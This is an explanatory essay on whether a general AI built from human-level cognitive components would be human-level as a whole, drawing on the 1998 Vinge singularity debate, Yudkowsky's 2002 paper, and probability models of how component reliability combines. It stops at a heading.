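# Does a general intelligence built from human-level components yield a human-level mind?

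## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Whether a general intelligence made of human-level parts would be a human-level mind is an open question in the theory of artificial intelligence. Psychologists can test a person's memory, eyesight, language and planning separately, and engineers can do the same with a machine. People disagree about what to expect of the machine as a whole once each of those abilities works about as well as an adult's.

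Suppose a machine can repeat back a string of seven digits, as most adults can. It names the objects in a photograph about as reliably as an adult does, answers questions about a page of prose with the usual number of mistakes, and solves a stacking puzzle in about the usual number of moves. Its builders then give it a job that needs all four abilities together for weeks, such as running a small shop. We can't predict from the test scores alone how well it will do. It might be an average shopkeeper. It might let the shelves go empty in plain view, because what it sees never reaches the part that plans. Or it could run the shop better than any living shopkeeper, because its parts exchange information faster and more fully than the parts of a brain do.

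A *component*, or part, is a cognitive function, such as working memory or planning, that researchers can test on its own. The *whole* is the complete mind, measured by what it achieves on tasks that need many components together. *Human-level* means performing about as well as an ordinary competent adult. The term can describe either a part or the whole, and people switch between the two uses without noticing, so it always needs a noun after it to show which is meant.

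An *infrahuman* intelligence has the same general character as human intelligence but is substantially weaker overall. A *transhuman* intelligence is substantially more capable overall than any human mind. The *human range* lies between them and runs from the ability of the weakest healthy adult to that of the strongest. A roughly human-level intelligence falls within this range.

Two further things about a mind can vary while the test scores of its parts stay put. One is its *architecture*: how the components connect, share information and come under control. The other is its *implementation level*, the physical machinery that carries out the mind's functions, such as neurons or transistors. Given both, there is some function that takes the levels of the components and returns the level of the whole. Call it the *combining rule*:

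$$W = f(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n;\ A, I)$$

Here $W$ is the level of the whole, the $c$'s are the levels of the components, $A$ is the architecture and $I$ is the implementation level. If every $c$ is at the level of an ordinary adult, and $A$ and $I$ are those of the human brain, then $W$ is that level too, because the component levels were taken from ordinary adults. If $A$ or $I$ is different, $W$ is no longer guaranteed to be at that level. The three possible results for the shopkeeping machine are three possible values of $W$, and we can't tell from the human case alone which one is correct.

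### The exchange of 1998

The question came up as a side issue in a debate about Vernor Vinge's idea of a coming "singularity", a point at which people create minds greater than their own and ordinary forecasting stops working. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had been speaking about it since the 1980s. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to get the idea examined properly. He invited 34 people to comment, including Marvin Minsky, Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, the statistician who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would carry humanity past its biological limits.

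One of the thirteen was Max More, a philosopher and a leading figure in that movement. More had noticed that most of Vinge's listeners balked at human-level AI but then accepted the step beyond it with little objection. More, by contrast, had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point but questioned the "immediate jump" from there to superintelligence, partly because human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it.

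He did concede that running the same mind faster was one easy way past the human level. Vinge called the result "weak superhumanity". In one of the list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge wrote that uploads, human minds copied into a computer, "would not become much greater within themselves" if run at a higher clock rate, though the outside world would still be dealing with a form of superhumanity. Speed is therefore an awkward case for the definitions above, because a fast ordinary mind is transhuman at any work with a deadline but not at problems that an ordinary person couldn't solve even with unlimited time.

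Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, answered More on the list on 7 September. His post, *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)* (Yudkowsky, 1998), called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science "and therefore answerable". The post is a set of extracts. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) gives the full reply, including the examples, and usefully distinguishes between two machines that people would both call "human-equivalent".

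The first machine has every human ability, plus what Yudkowsky called the AI Advantage, the speed and exactness with which a computer carries out simple steps. He wrote that such a machine "isn't human equivalent at all" and is well into the transhuman range. He used chess as an illustration. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov the year before, examined millions of positions without understanding any of them. Yudkowsky suggested that combining the two in one mind would produce a Kasparov who wonders how to bring a queen to a certain square and blanks out for a fraction of a second while the machinery checks a million moves. If the two were merged more closely, the dozen positions that Kasparov consciously considers would already be the dozen most plausible futures, five moves ahead. He made the same point about programming. People have no brain area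 for code, so writing it is rather like learning geometry without a visual cortex. A machine could have a "codic cortex" that perceives code directly.

The second machine has only some human abilities, or weaker versions of them, but the AI Advantage makes up the difference, so its overall ability is roughly human. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might stay at the human level for a while, ten years at most, if its available computing power and the efficiency of its design happened to balance.

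The first description specifies the parts (all the human ones, at full strength) and leaves open what the whole will be. The second specifies a whole at the human level, with some parts below a person's and some far above. More was commenting on the whole, an AI that has reached an overall human capacity, but Yudkowsky says he first read the comment as being about the parts. So for much of the argument the two men were discussing different machines, and each may have been right about the one he had in mind.

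The first description also includes more than human-level components. A machine with all the human abilities plus a chip's speed and exactness has something that is already superhuman by itself, since even a pocket calculator beats every adult at long division. A sceptic can fairly say that this built in the transhuman verdict from the start, because anything that equals a person in every respect and beats a person in one is ahead of a person. Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that the human abilities and the chip's advantages "combine synergetically", so that a machine with both is more capable than a human with a fast computer on the desk. Kasparov with Deep Blue's search inside his own perception would be a different sort of player from Kasparov sitting next to Deep Blue. This claim about architecture may well be true, but in 1998 it rested on an imagined case.

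The list did not settle any of this. On 11 September, Hanson complained in the same thread that many people expected an upheaval but few agreed on what it would be or why to expect it. He had wanted everyone to examine only Vinge's version, so he decided he should stop responding to Yudkowsky. Five days later, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." Neither of Vinge's claims bears on how a human-level machine gets past the human level, or whether a machine with human-level parts is human-level to begin with.

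### The paper of 2002

By his account, Yudkowsky's attempt to answer More outgrew the essay and became a separate document on how to build an AI that improves itself. He announced it in *Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, where he credited More with prompting it by "challenging the assertion that human AI implies transhuman AI". A second version followed in May 2000, which Yudkowsky (2000) introduced to the list in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

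The most developed statement came two years later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which set out a theory of what the parts of a mind are and how they fit together. Yudkowsky was by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the paper was meant to be a chapter in a book on general AI edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. It was published five years later under the same title (Yudkowsky, 2007).

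Yudkowsky's theory treats intelligence as a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems, with no single essence for a programmer to find. Most of the subsystems specialise in a job inside the mind rather than a task in the world. He compares them with the heart, which supplies the rest of the body with oxygen but does not help an animal catch prey in the way legs do. Removing the heart would kill the animal, not just slow it down. He arranges the subsystems in five layers, each resting on the one below: code (or neurons, in people), sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The higher layers also use the senses for mental imagery.

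Others working on general AI at the time also thought in components. Peter Voss's *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter in the same book, describes general intelligence as a limited number of distinct but highly integrated functional components. Both men assumed that a mind can be divided into components, and both thought that merely collecting good components was not enough. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could match human deliberation by writing one specialised program per type of problem and adding them together, and he suspected that such programs would fall short of humanlike performance even in most single fields.

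His scheme also complicates the word "component". He separates the subsystems of a mind from its talents, and its talents from its competence in particular fields. Each talent draws on several subsystems, and each subsystem contributes to several talents. Talents combine with acquired expertise, again many to many, to produce competence at chess or carpentry. An examiner observes only this competence. When the shopkeeping machine repeats its seven digits, the examiner learns that something in it can hold seven digits for a few seconds, but not whether that something is connected to the machine's planning and language as a person's working memory is. Two machines could get identical scores on every separate test and work quite differently inside. Anyone who reasons from "every part tests at the human level" to a conclusion about the whole must first justify inferring a machine's internal organization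 from its test scores.

The vocabulary of levels comes from a list near the end of the paper, where Yudkowsky sorts AI systems by overall intelligence. The lowest level is tool-level AI. Programmers either specify its behaviour directly or give it a method for learning in one field. The next level is *prehuman* AI. Its intelligence is not a significant subset of human intelligence, but it has interlocking subsystems, some of them recognisable, and behaves in at least some mind-like ways. In Yudkowsky's example, a general kitchen robot might count as a prehuman chef, but a toaster oven would not.

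Infrahuman AI is the next step up, and its definition has more conditions. The system's intelligence must be of the same basic character as a human's and substantially inferior overall. It may still beat people in a few fields where it has senses or machinery that they lack. He proposes a test: do people who talk to the system recognise a mind on the other end? An AI that cannot communicate with other minds or model them, even crudely, and cannot learn to, is not infrahuman. (The test is more than twenty years old, and a reader who has used a modern chatbot will see the difficulty with it.)

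The list stops there, and Yudkowsky defines neither human-equivalent nor transhuman AI. He points out the omission himself and adds that AI researchers treated the territory beyond as taboo. He also left out human equivalence because he thought it would be too much of a coincidence for a machine to settle at the human level, and because he doubted that a machine would ever show a human *balance* of abilities. Citing Voss, he describes a mind as having an "ability surface" with hills and spikes. A machine's spikes will be in odd places. It may be hopeless at things a child finds easy and still outdo every expert at something else. "Human-level" then describes at best its average ability, which depends on how much weight the judge gives to each task. This is a weakness in the notion of a human-level whole, and no definition fully removes it. Judging the whole by tasks that need many components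 together, like the shop, at least prevents one exceptional ability from deciding the result.

On his website, Yudkowsky later described everything he had written up to 2002 as "completely obsolete". He no longer considered the theory in *Levels of Organization* useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thought it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. His change of view should count against using the five layers as a blueprint. It weakens the definitions less, because they require only that infrahuman and transhuman minds be possible. It weakens the arguments about where the human level lies even less, because they draw mostly on evolution and hardware and have to be judged on that basis.

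### Three questions that run together

People who argue over human-level AI are often answering different questions. One is how capable the machine is when somebody first connects the parts and switches it on. Another is how long a machine stays at a given level once it is there. A third is whether the machine goes on to make itself more capable.

More's phrase "immediate jump" combines two ideas: that a human-level machine would quickly surpass that level, and that it would do so through its own efforts. He granted that the machine would reach human level but doubted both ideas. In his reply, Yudkowsky went straight from "human-equivalent" to how well the machine could program, without discussing how much time would pass between reaching human level and improving itself.

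Yudkowsky's own forecast in that post shows how much the answers can differ. He expected a self-improving AI to get stuck for a while at an infrahuman level, then rapidly improve itself past the human level without stopping. In 2002 he again expected the first general AI to start low. He thought the right set of subsystems, even crude ones, might work together as a "complete but imbecilic mind", which its programmers, and later the AI itself, could improve. He gave the transhuman answer only for a machine with the full set of human abilities.

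An answer to one question also doesn't settle the others. A machine could be infrahuman overall and still program well enough to improve itself, which Yudkowsky thought quite likely for an AI with a built-in sense for code. A transhuman machine could stay unchanged for decades because nobody had given it access to its own program. A machine could also pass quickly through the human level without improving itself. Yudkowsky noted that computing power per dollar was doubling about every eighteen months in 2002, so a project could raise its machine above the human level just by buying a bigger computer.

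The strongest claim in the 2002 paper on this subject is that infrahuman and transhuman AI are both "plausible as self-consistent durable entities", and human-equivalent AI is not. If that is right, a machine would not stay at the human level for long, but it could still have been at that level when it was first switched on.

The question is how capable a general intelligence would be when first assembled from components that each perform at the level of an ordinary adult. The whole is measured after the components are connected but before anyone, including the machine itself, changes anything. Self-improvement and bigger computers come later and start from that measured level.

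## How can a whole differ in level from its parts?

The combining rule is easier to argue about in convenient units. Score a component 1 if it performs at the level of an ordinary adult and 0.5 if it manages half of that, and score the whole in the same way. A person then scores 1 on every component and 1 overall. For a machine built from human-level components, the rule reads

$$W_{\text{machine}} = f(1, 1, \ldots, 1;\ A_{\text{machine}}, I_{\text{machine}})$$

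Everyone in the dispute is guessing at this one number.

A machine built from human-level parts differs in level from a person only if its parts cooperate better or worse than the brain's do. People often conclude that good parts must add up to something greater than a person because a mind is more than the sum of its parts, but this is also true of the human mind. Suppose ten human components achieve a hundred times as much together as they would separately. A person's overall score of 1 already includes that gain, because it is part of what makes an ordinary adult so capable. A machine whose parts cooperate equally well gets the same gain and also scores 1.

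### Averages and weak links

The simplest combining rules are averages. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, sets out a family of them for scoring AI systems on ten or so cognitive abilities:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{c_1^{\,p} + c_2^{\,p} + \cdots + c_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ controls how far strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. At $p = 1$ the formula is the arithmetic mean, so a point gained on one component offsets a point lost on another. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores), and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ falls without limit, only the weakest component counts.

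Imagine a mind with ten components, nine of them ordinary and one, say long-term memory, very poor or missing altogether.

| Rule | All ten at 1 | Nine at 1, one at 0.2 | Nine at 1, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The rules give very different results for the forgetful mind. The last column is evidence against the arithmetic mean, at least for parts that a mind can't do without. An arithmetic mean would put the animal without a heart in Yudkowsky's comparison at 90% of full function.

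All four rules give 1 in the first column because an average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, and here every input is 1. This also holds for rules that favour the strongest parts. The economic model in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines a weak-link effect in production with a "superstar" effect, where national output depends disproportionately on the most productive sectors. If all sectors are equally productive, there is no superstar effect.

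So whether a mind is only as good as its weakest part matters a good deal for real AI systems, whose parts are very uneven, but not for a machine whose parts are all at 1. Even for real systems, choosing $p$ means deciding how strictly to mark an uneven profile, and that choice doesn't predict how well a forgetful machine would run a shop.

### Chains, and the value of checking

Probabilities behave differently from averages. Take a job of 100 steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time, where a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is

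$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The whole is now far less reliable than any of its parts.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of wages and national income on this kind of multiplication. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer defines a worker's skill at a task, $q$, as the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that worker's handling. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one item in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off the value. Leaving out machinery and other capital, expected output is

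$$y = nB\, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $B$ is the output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Halve the skill in two tasks, such as accounting and machine maintenance, and output falls by 75%, however good everyone else is.

The formula's result need not depend on how finely we divide the work, as Kremer's example of a waiter shows. We can treat waiting on a table as one task with a $q$ of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) with a $q$ of about 0.99 each, and the product is the same. More tasks mean more risk only if they bring new ways to go wrong. Likewise, listing forty cognitive components of a mind instead of ten doesn't make the mind more fragile.

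A person with the same 99% steps and the same rule also finishes 37% of the time, so multiplication alone doesn't separate the machine from the person. But it magnifies small differences between parts. Suppose a job has 50 tasks and an ordinary adult gets each one right 97% of the time. The adult finishes 22% of such jobs. A machine at 96% finishes 13%, and one at 98% finishes 36%. A psychologist who gave each component a hundred-question test would probably call all three scores human-level. Yet one machine finishes about 60% as many jobs as the person and the other about 167% as many, with no difference in architecture. The argument about rows of 1s therefore holds only if the components match a person's very closely, and "about human-level" may be too loose a standard when the rule is a long product.

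The figure of 37% rests on two assumptions. One is that mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. If mistakes cluster instead, the chain is more likely to succeed. In the extreme case, where all 100 steps succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on whether the worker slept well, the chain succeeds 99% of the time.

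The other assumption is that nobody notices a mistake and fixes it. Kremer considers a version of his model in which workers can at least notice mistakes. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. If a painting has ten stages that each succeed 90% of the time, and nobody inspects it until the end, one good painting takes about 29 stages of work on average, counting the failures. With equally skilled painters, the average drops to about 19 if the painters reject spoiled canvases at each stage, and to about 11 if they can also scrape off a bad stage and redo only that.

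The same thing happens to the chain of 100 steps if a check follows each step and the worker repeats the step until it passes. Suppose the check never rejects good work but passes some bad work.

| Share of mistakes that the check catches | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Every step in the table is 99% reliable. People get through long jobs largely because they notice when something looks wrong and go back, and a machine could match a person at every step but lack this habit. Someone might reply that the ability to notice mistakes is itself a component, which raises the separate dispute over whether whatever makes the parts of a mind work together also counts as a part.

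A backup is another remedy. Kremer mentions assigning two people to a critical task such as flying a plane, so that the second can take over if the first fails. With ten tasks at 95% each, a chain without backups succeeds 60% of the time. If every task has an equally good backup that fails independently, the chain succeeds 97.5% of the time. Kremer's main model rules out such backups, since he assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, keeps this kind of work but adds "foolproof" jobs, where two mediocre workers supply as much effective labour as one excellent worker. Mental work surely includes both kinds. Two careless readers can search a long document for a name almost as well as one careful reader, but two people who don't understand a proof won't come to understand it by working together.

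### Votes

A backup helps only if somebody can tell that the first attempt failed, but a vote can help even when nobody knows which answers are wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, analyzed how this works in 1785. Suppose 101 judges vote independently on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, far more often than any single judge, so the group's accuracy can't be an average of its members' accuracy. If each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, far less often than any single judge.

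Condorcet's theorem has two premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) examines. Every judge must have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the judges must be right or wrong independently of one another. If both premises hold, a larger odd-numbered jury is more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

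The independence premise is the weak one. Judges who never meet and vote in secret can still make the same mistake, because they heard the same lying witness or sat in the same hot courtroom. Suppose three questions in four are straightforward and each judge gets 70% of those right, while the fourth is misleading and each judge gets only 30% of those right. Each judge is still right 60% of the time. But a majority of 101 judges now gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. Adding another million judges wouldn't help. A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which the encyclopedia also covers, shows that as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither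 answer.

Clustered errors therefore make a vote less reliable, though they make a chain more reliable. If all 101 judges always agree, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than one judge alone. Voting among copies of a single program likewise adds nothing if they receive the same input and run in the same way.

Voting has limited use inside a mind, because components such as memory and planning don't answer the same question. Sight and touch sometimes do, as when the shopkeeping machine looks into a box and also feels whether it is full, and then a second check is useful. But if the machine's vision overcounts the tins on a shelf, its memory stores the wrong count, its planning orders too few, and its language reports the figure confidently. The agreement among these four components adds no evidence that the count is right, because the other three all relied on vision.

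Majority voting is also only one way to combine judges' decisions. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argue that who gathers what information, and who passes it to whom, critically affects how individual errors combine. Suppose two reviewers independently approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If a project needs both signatures, 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones go ahead. If it needs only one, the figures are 96% and 36%. The best architecture therefore depends partly on the work, since requiring both signatures prevents more failures but also misses more successes.

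### Von Neumann's unreliable organs

The mathematician John von Neumann went beyond juries and asked how a computer or a nervous system could work properly when its basic parts sometimes misfire. He gave his answer in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann 1952), five lectures at the California Institute of Technology that were published in 1956.

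He starts with the damage. Imagine a loop that remembers a single yes or no by passing it round and round, and let each pass flip the answer with probability $\varepsilon$. After $s$ passes, the chance that the loop still holds the right answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\varepsilon)^s$$

If a bit has a 1% chance of being flipped on each of 100 passes, it ends up correct 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. This is higher than the 37% chance of getting through the whole chain without an error, because a second flip undoes the first. With more passes, the output tends toward what von Neumann called "irrelevancy", where it has lost all connection with the input.

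His first remedy is to build three copies of a network and send their outputs to a "majority organ", a device that repeats whatever at least two of the three say. The device itself also fails with probability $\varepsilon$. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$, and the combined output is wrong with probability

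$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If this is repeated stage after stage and $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth, the error settles at a fixed level, however long the process runs. Organs that fail 8% of the time can hold the error at about 10%. When $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, the error rises towards one half from any lower starting level, so the triplication achieves nothing in the long run. Even when $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth, the system cannot be more reliable than its last organ, because nothing comes after that organ to correct its errors.

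The remedy also requires an impractically large number of organs. The version that von Neumann could prove works for any network needs organs that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and it triples their number for each additional step in the longest chain. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ organs, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe.

His second remedy, *multiplexing*, replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands that all carry the same message. If at least 93% of the wires are active, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% are, it means no. At each stage the machine scrambles the wires at random and, if the bundle has drifted towards the middle, pushes it back to the nearer extreme. With organs that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires goes wrong in about 3% of operations, a bundle of 5,000 a few times in a million, and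 a bundle of 10,000 less than once in a billion. The last organ no longer sets the limit, because the message doesn't depend on any single wire. But if the organs fail more than about 1.07% of the time, no bundle is big enough to make the machine reliable.

Von Neumann applied his calculation to a brain, assuming $10^{13}$ basic organs acting ten times a second and allowing one serious error every 10,000 years. He found that this would take bundles of 20,000 to 30,000 wires. He thought this hopeless for the vacuum tubes of his day but not unreasonable for neurons, though he doubted that real nervous systems follow so rigid a plan. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain.

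His organs, though, are neurons and relays, which belong to the implementation level and are not components in the sense that working memory and planning are. If a brain uses thousands of redundant neurons to hold seven digits steady, that redundancy has already raised the person's score on the digit test, and a machine with the same score has matched the benefit by some other means. The combining rule should therefore not count it again. Only redundancy between components, such as a second route from sight to planning, can change the level of the whole without changing the component scores.

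His calculations also assume that errors are independent, which he called unrealistic. A real neuron's failure rate may change with its inputs, history and surroundings. Loops add to the problem because an error can travel round and return to where it started. Then "the machine remembers its mistakes", as he put it, and errors can grow instead of cancelling out. The random scrambling is there to prevent this. Gács (1986) similarly writes that reliable computing with unreliable components must use massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. A mind is full of loops. Memory feeds planning and the plan goes back into memory, so one wrong belief can return many times and look like new evidence, and whether it gets caught depends on the architecture.

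### The premise that the argument needs

We therefore can't infer that a whole is human-level because every part is. The table of checks gives a counterexample. If the person gets 99% of steps right and catches 90% of their mistakes, they finish 90% of hundred-step jobs. A machine that is just as accurate at each step but does no checking finishes 37%, so its $W$ is about 0.4. If the machine catches 99% of its mistakes, its $W$ is about 1.1.

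The same counterexample refutes any direct inference from human-level parts to an infrahuman or a transhuman whole. All three conclusions need a premise about $f$. The human-level conclusion requires that the machine's connections and machinery serve its parts about as well as the brain's serve a person's. The infrahuman conclusion requires that they do this worse, and the transhuman conclusion that they do it better. Yudkowsky's claim that human abilities and a chip's speed reinforce one another is a premise for the transhuman conclusion. Probability theory neither supports it nor counts against it, because the same formulas apply whether a designer leaves out a check or adds a better one.

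The mathematics also doesn't determine how large the difference would be, which depends partly on the choice of job. If a person finishes 90% of hundred-step jobs, a better-organized machine can do only about a tenth better, while a badly organized one can fall to zero. On thousand-step jobs, the person succeeds 36% of the time and the better machine 90%, so the machine's $W$ rises from 1.1 to 2.5 with the same parts and wiring. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of how a machine works and still disagree about whether to call it transhuman, because one is thinking of jobs people usually finish and the other of jobs at which they usually fail.

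## How good a designer was evolution?

One way to predict how well a machine's parts will work together is to ask how well natural selection assembled the human brain. If it did the job poorly, an ordinary adult mind is a clumsy assembly of good parts, and a skilful builder could make a transhuman mind from parts no better than ours. If it did the job very well, human engineers will probably do worse with equally good parts, and their machine will be infrahuman.

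Only evolution's skill at assembling components matters here. Engineers might need fifty years to match human eyesight, but once they do, the machine scores 1 for eyesight, the same as a person. The comparison therefore excludes much of what people admire in evolution's work, such as the eye, and covers only the architecture, $A$ in the combining rule.

### What natural selection does badly

Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that, from an engineer's point of view, evolution is "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero". Mutations change genes at random and without foresight. The only test is whether the whole animal leaves more offspring, so no part is tested separately.

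Evolution is also slow. In any generation, some individuals have more surviving children than others, and all selection on every varying gene in the body comes from that difference. If a child who plans slightly better than others dies of a fever, the death contributes to selection for fever resistance, not for planning. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, cite a limit of a few bits of information per generation. The exact figure depends on the model, but at five bits, the 4,000 generations in 100,000 years would add 20,000 bits, about a page of print, compared with Yudkowsky's figure of 750 megabytes for the whole genome. Those 20,000 bits would include changes to digestion, skin and disease resistance as well as to the mind.

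It follows that old adaptations should be more refined than recent ones. Eyesight has had hundreds of millions of years of selection. Deliberation, Yudkowsky's word for conscious step-by-step reasoning, has had very little. A standard calculation in genetics, which Bostrom and Sandberg use, shows how little. If a mutation gives its carriers a fractional advantage $s$ in reproduction, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about $1 + s$ per generation. To get from 0.01% of the population to half of it, the ratio has to rise from 1 in 9,999 to 1, which takes about

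$$t \approx \frac{\ln 9999}{s} \approx \frac{9.2}{s}$$

generations. An advantage of 10% needs 92 generations, or 2,300 years. An advantage of 0.1% needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, and surveys of wild species suggest that selection on most traits is fairly weak.

Yudkowsky dated modern humans to the last 50,000 to 100,000 years. In 100,000 years, the mutation with the 0.1% advantage would rise from 0.01% to only about 0.5% of the population. He concluded that there had been time to adjust quantities, but not really enough to build a complex new mechanism. The conclusion is sensitive to the date. Bostrom and Sandberg estimate that the conditions to which people adapted lasted at least 200,000 years, and in that time the same mutation would reach about 23%. But a complex mechanism needs many such mutations. If each one is useful only after the previous one has become common, five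 in a row would still take more than a million years.

Evolution's third weakness as a designer is that each new gene has to be useful given the genes that are already common. Yudkowsky imagines a simplified eye that needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each present in 20% of the population. The chance that one individual has all five is $0.2^5$, or 1 in 3,125. Selection can hardly favour a lens gene for working well with a retina if most of its carriers have no retina. A change that helps only in combination with another rare change, and does harm without it, has almost no chance of spreading.

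Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter words called codons. Four letters give $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ codons, but these have only 21 meanings: 20 amino acids, which are the building blocks of proteins, and a signal to stop. Why has no spare codon come to stand for a twenty-first amino acid, which would allow new kinds of protein?

Suppose two codons code for the same amino acid, and a mutation makes the second code for a different one. Every gene that contains the second codon now puts the wrong amino acid into its protein. The paper argues that this would wreck almost everything in a complex organism, unless millions of other changes happened throughout the genome at once. A programmer would first replace every instance of the second codon with the first, which leaves the proteins unchanged, and then give the unused codon its new meaning. Selection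 doesn't favour those replacements, because none of them brings any benefit until the last one is complete.

The example shows that evolution can't easily revise a foundation once other things depend on it. It is weaker evidence that this foundation is bad, because some of the apparent waste protects against mistakes. If several codons code for the same amino acid, a copying error that turns one into another does no harm.

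Something similar may have happened in the brain. Deliberation grew out of older systems for sight, memory and emotion, so it suits them fairly well, but they suit it badly because they took shape before it existed. Yudkowsky points out that people can't observe or direct the formation of their own memories, can't see how their attention gets allocated, and can hardly shift processing power from one mental system to another as needed. A shopkeeper who wants to remember a price can't store it at will. She has to repeat it to herself, and even that may not work. Nor can she close her eyes and use the idle visual part of her brain for arithmetic.

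This is the most relevant of the four weaknesses because it concerns how the parts connect rather than how good they are. A builder who planned for deliberation from the start could give the planner direct access to memory. However, the paper doesn't estimate how much an adult loses by lacking that access, and more access isn't always better. For example, someone who could delete memories at will might delete embarrassing ones, even though those are often useful.

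### The case for the brain

In the same paper, Yudkowsky gives evolution a good deal of credit. He thought cumulative selection pressure on the simpler levels of the mind probably far exceeded anything a reasonably sized programming team could apply. Neurons have built-in support for recognising and completing patterns, which a computer might imitate only with enormous computing power. He also calls the human mind "proven software", although he later adds that people are not necessarily good software, "just old software".

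Most of what evolution did well as a designer went into the components, so their scores already include it. Long testing is an exception, because selection has tested the whole mind in every generation, while a newly assembled machine has never run before.

The paper uses face recognition to show how a builder could simplify the human design too far. People have a brain region that seems to specialise in faces, but patterns of impairment after brain damage suggest that it also helps them acquire very fine visual expertise of other kinds. A builder who saw only its role in recognising faces might leave it out or replace it with a separate face-recognising program. A machine with that program would recognise faces but might never learn to tell one warbler from another. Yudkowsky therefore warned that anyone tidying up the human design should be anxious about leaving something out.

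*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) gives an older, more general version of this warning: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name refers to the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. To reconstruct the reasoning, suppose a small genetic change would make people much more intelligent with no drawbacks. Small mutations occur repeatedly in a large population, and the extra intelligence would have helped carriers raise more children, so by now everyone would have the change. Since people don't have it, the change must either do less than it seems to do or have a drawback.

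Yudkowsky admitted in 1998 that Max More could use the law against him. Human beings all operate at roughly the same level, which might mark a general bottleneck, and with evolution as the designer, More's view "begins to sound almost inevitable". Yudkowsky answered that genes and embryonic growth wire people's brains, so any bottleneck limits that process and need not limit a mind that an intelligent programmer designs.

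The answer seems right but incomplete, because the law still has consequences for assembly. If you make one simple change to the brain's architecture, such as strengthening the connection between sight and planning, you should expect a mind that is no better, or one that is better but has some drawback, because natural selection has presumably already acted on that change. The law doesn't apply to architectures that evolution couldn't reach through a series of individually useful mutations. It also holds only if more intelligence would have helped our ancestors reproduce, and the only drawbacks it covers are those that harm reproduction, which a builder may not care about.

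Food is the clearest example. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the brain makes up 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the energy, and in newborns about 60%. An organ that consumes so much must have been under constant pressure to economise, so we should expect its circuits to use little energy for the work they do. This argument is indirect, and weaker than measuring the circuits themselves. It also partly supports the other side, because a brain that evolved to save food will have given up performance wherever the gain didn't justify the extra calories. Yudkowsky proposed in 1998 that brains stopped growing because the benefit of more neurons no longer justified the food they required. The brain can therefore be very efficient per calorie and still have fewer connections than a designer with ample energy would want.

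### When a builder can do better

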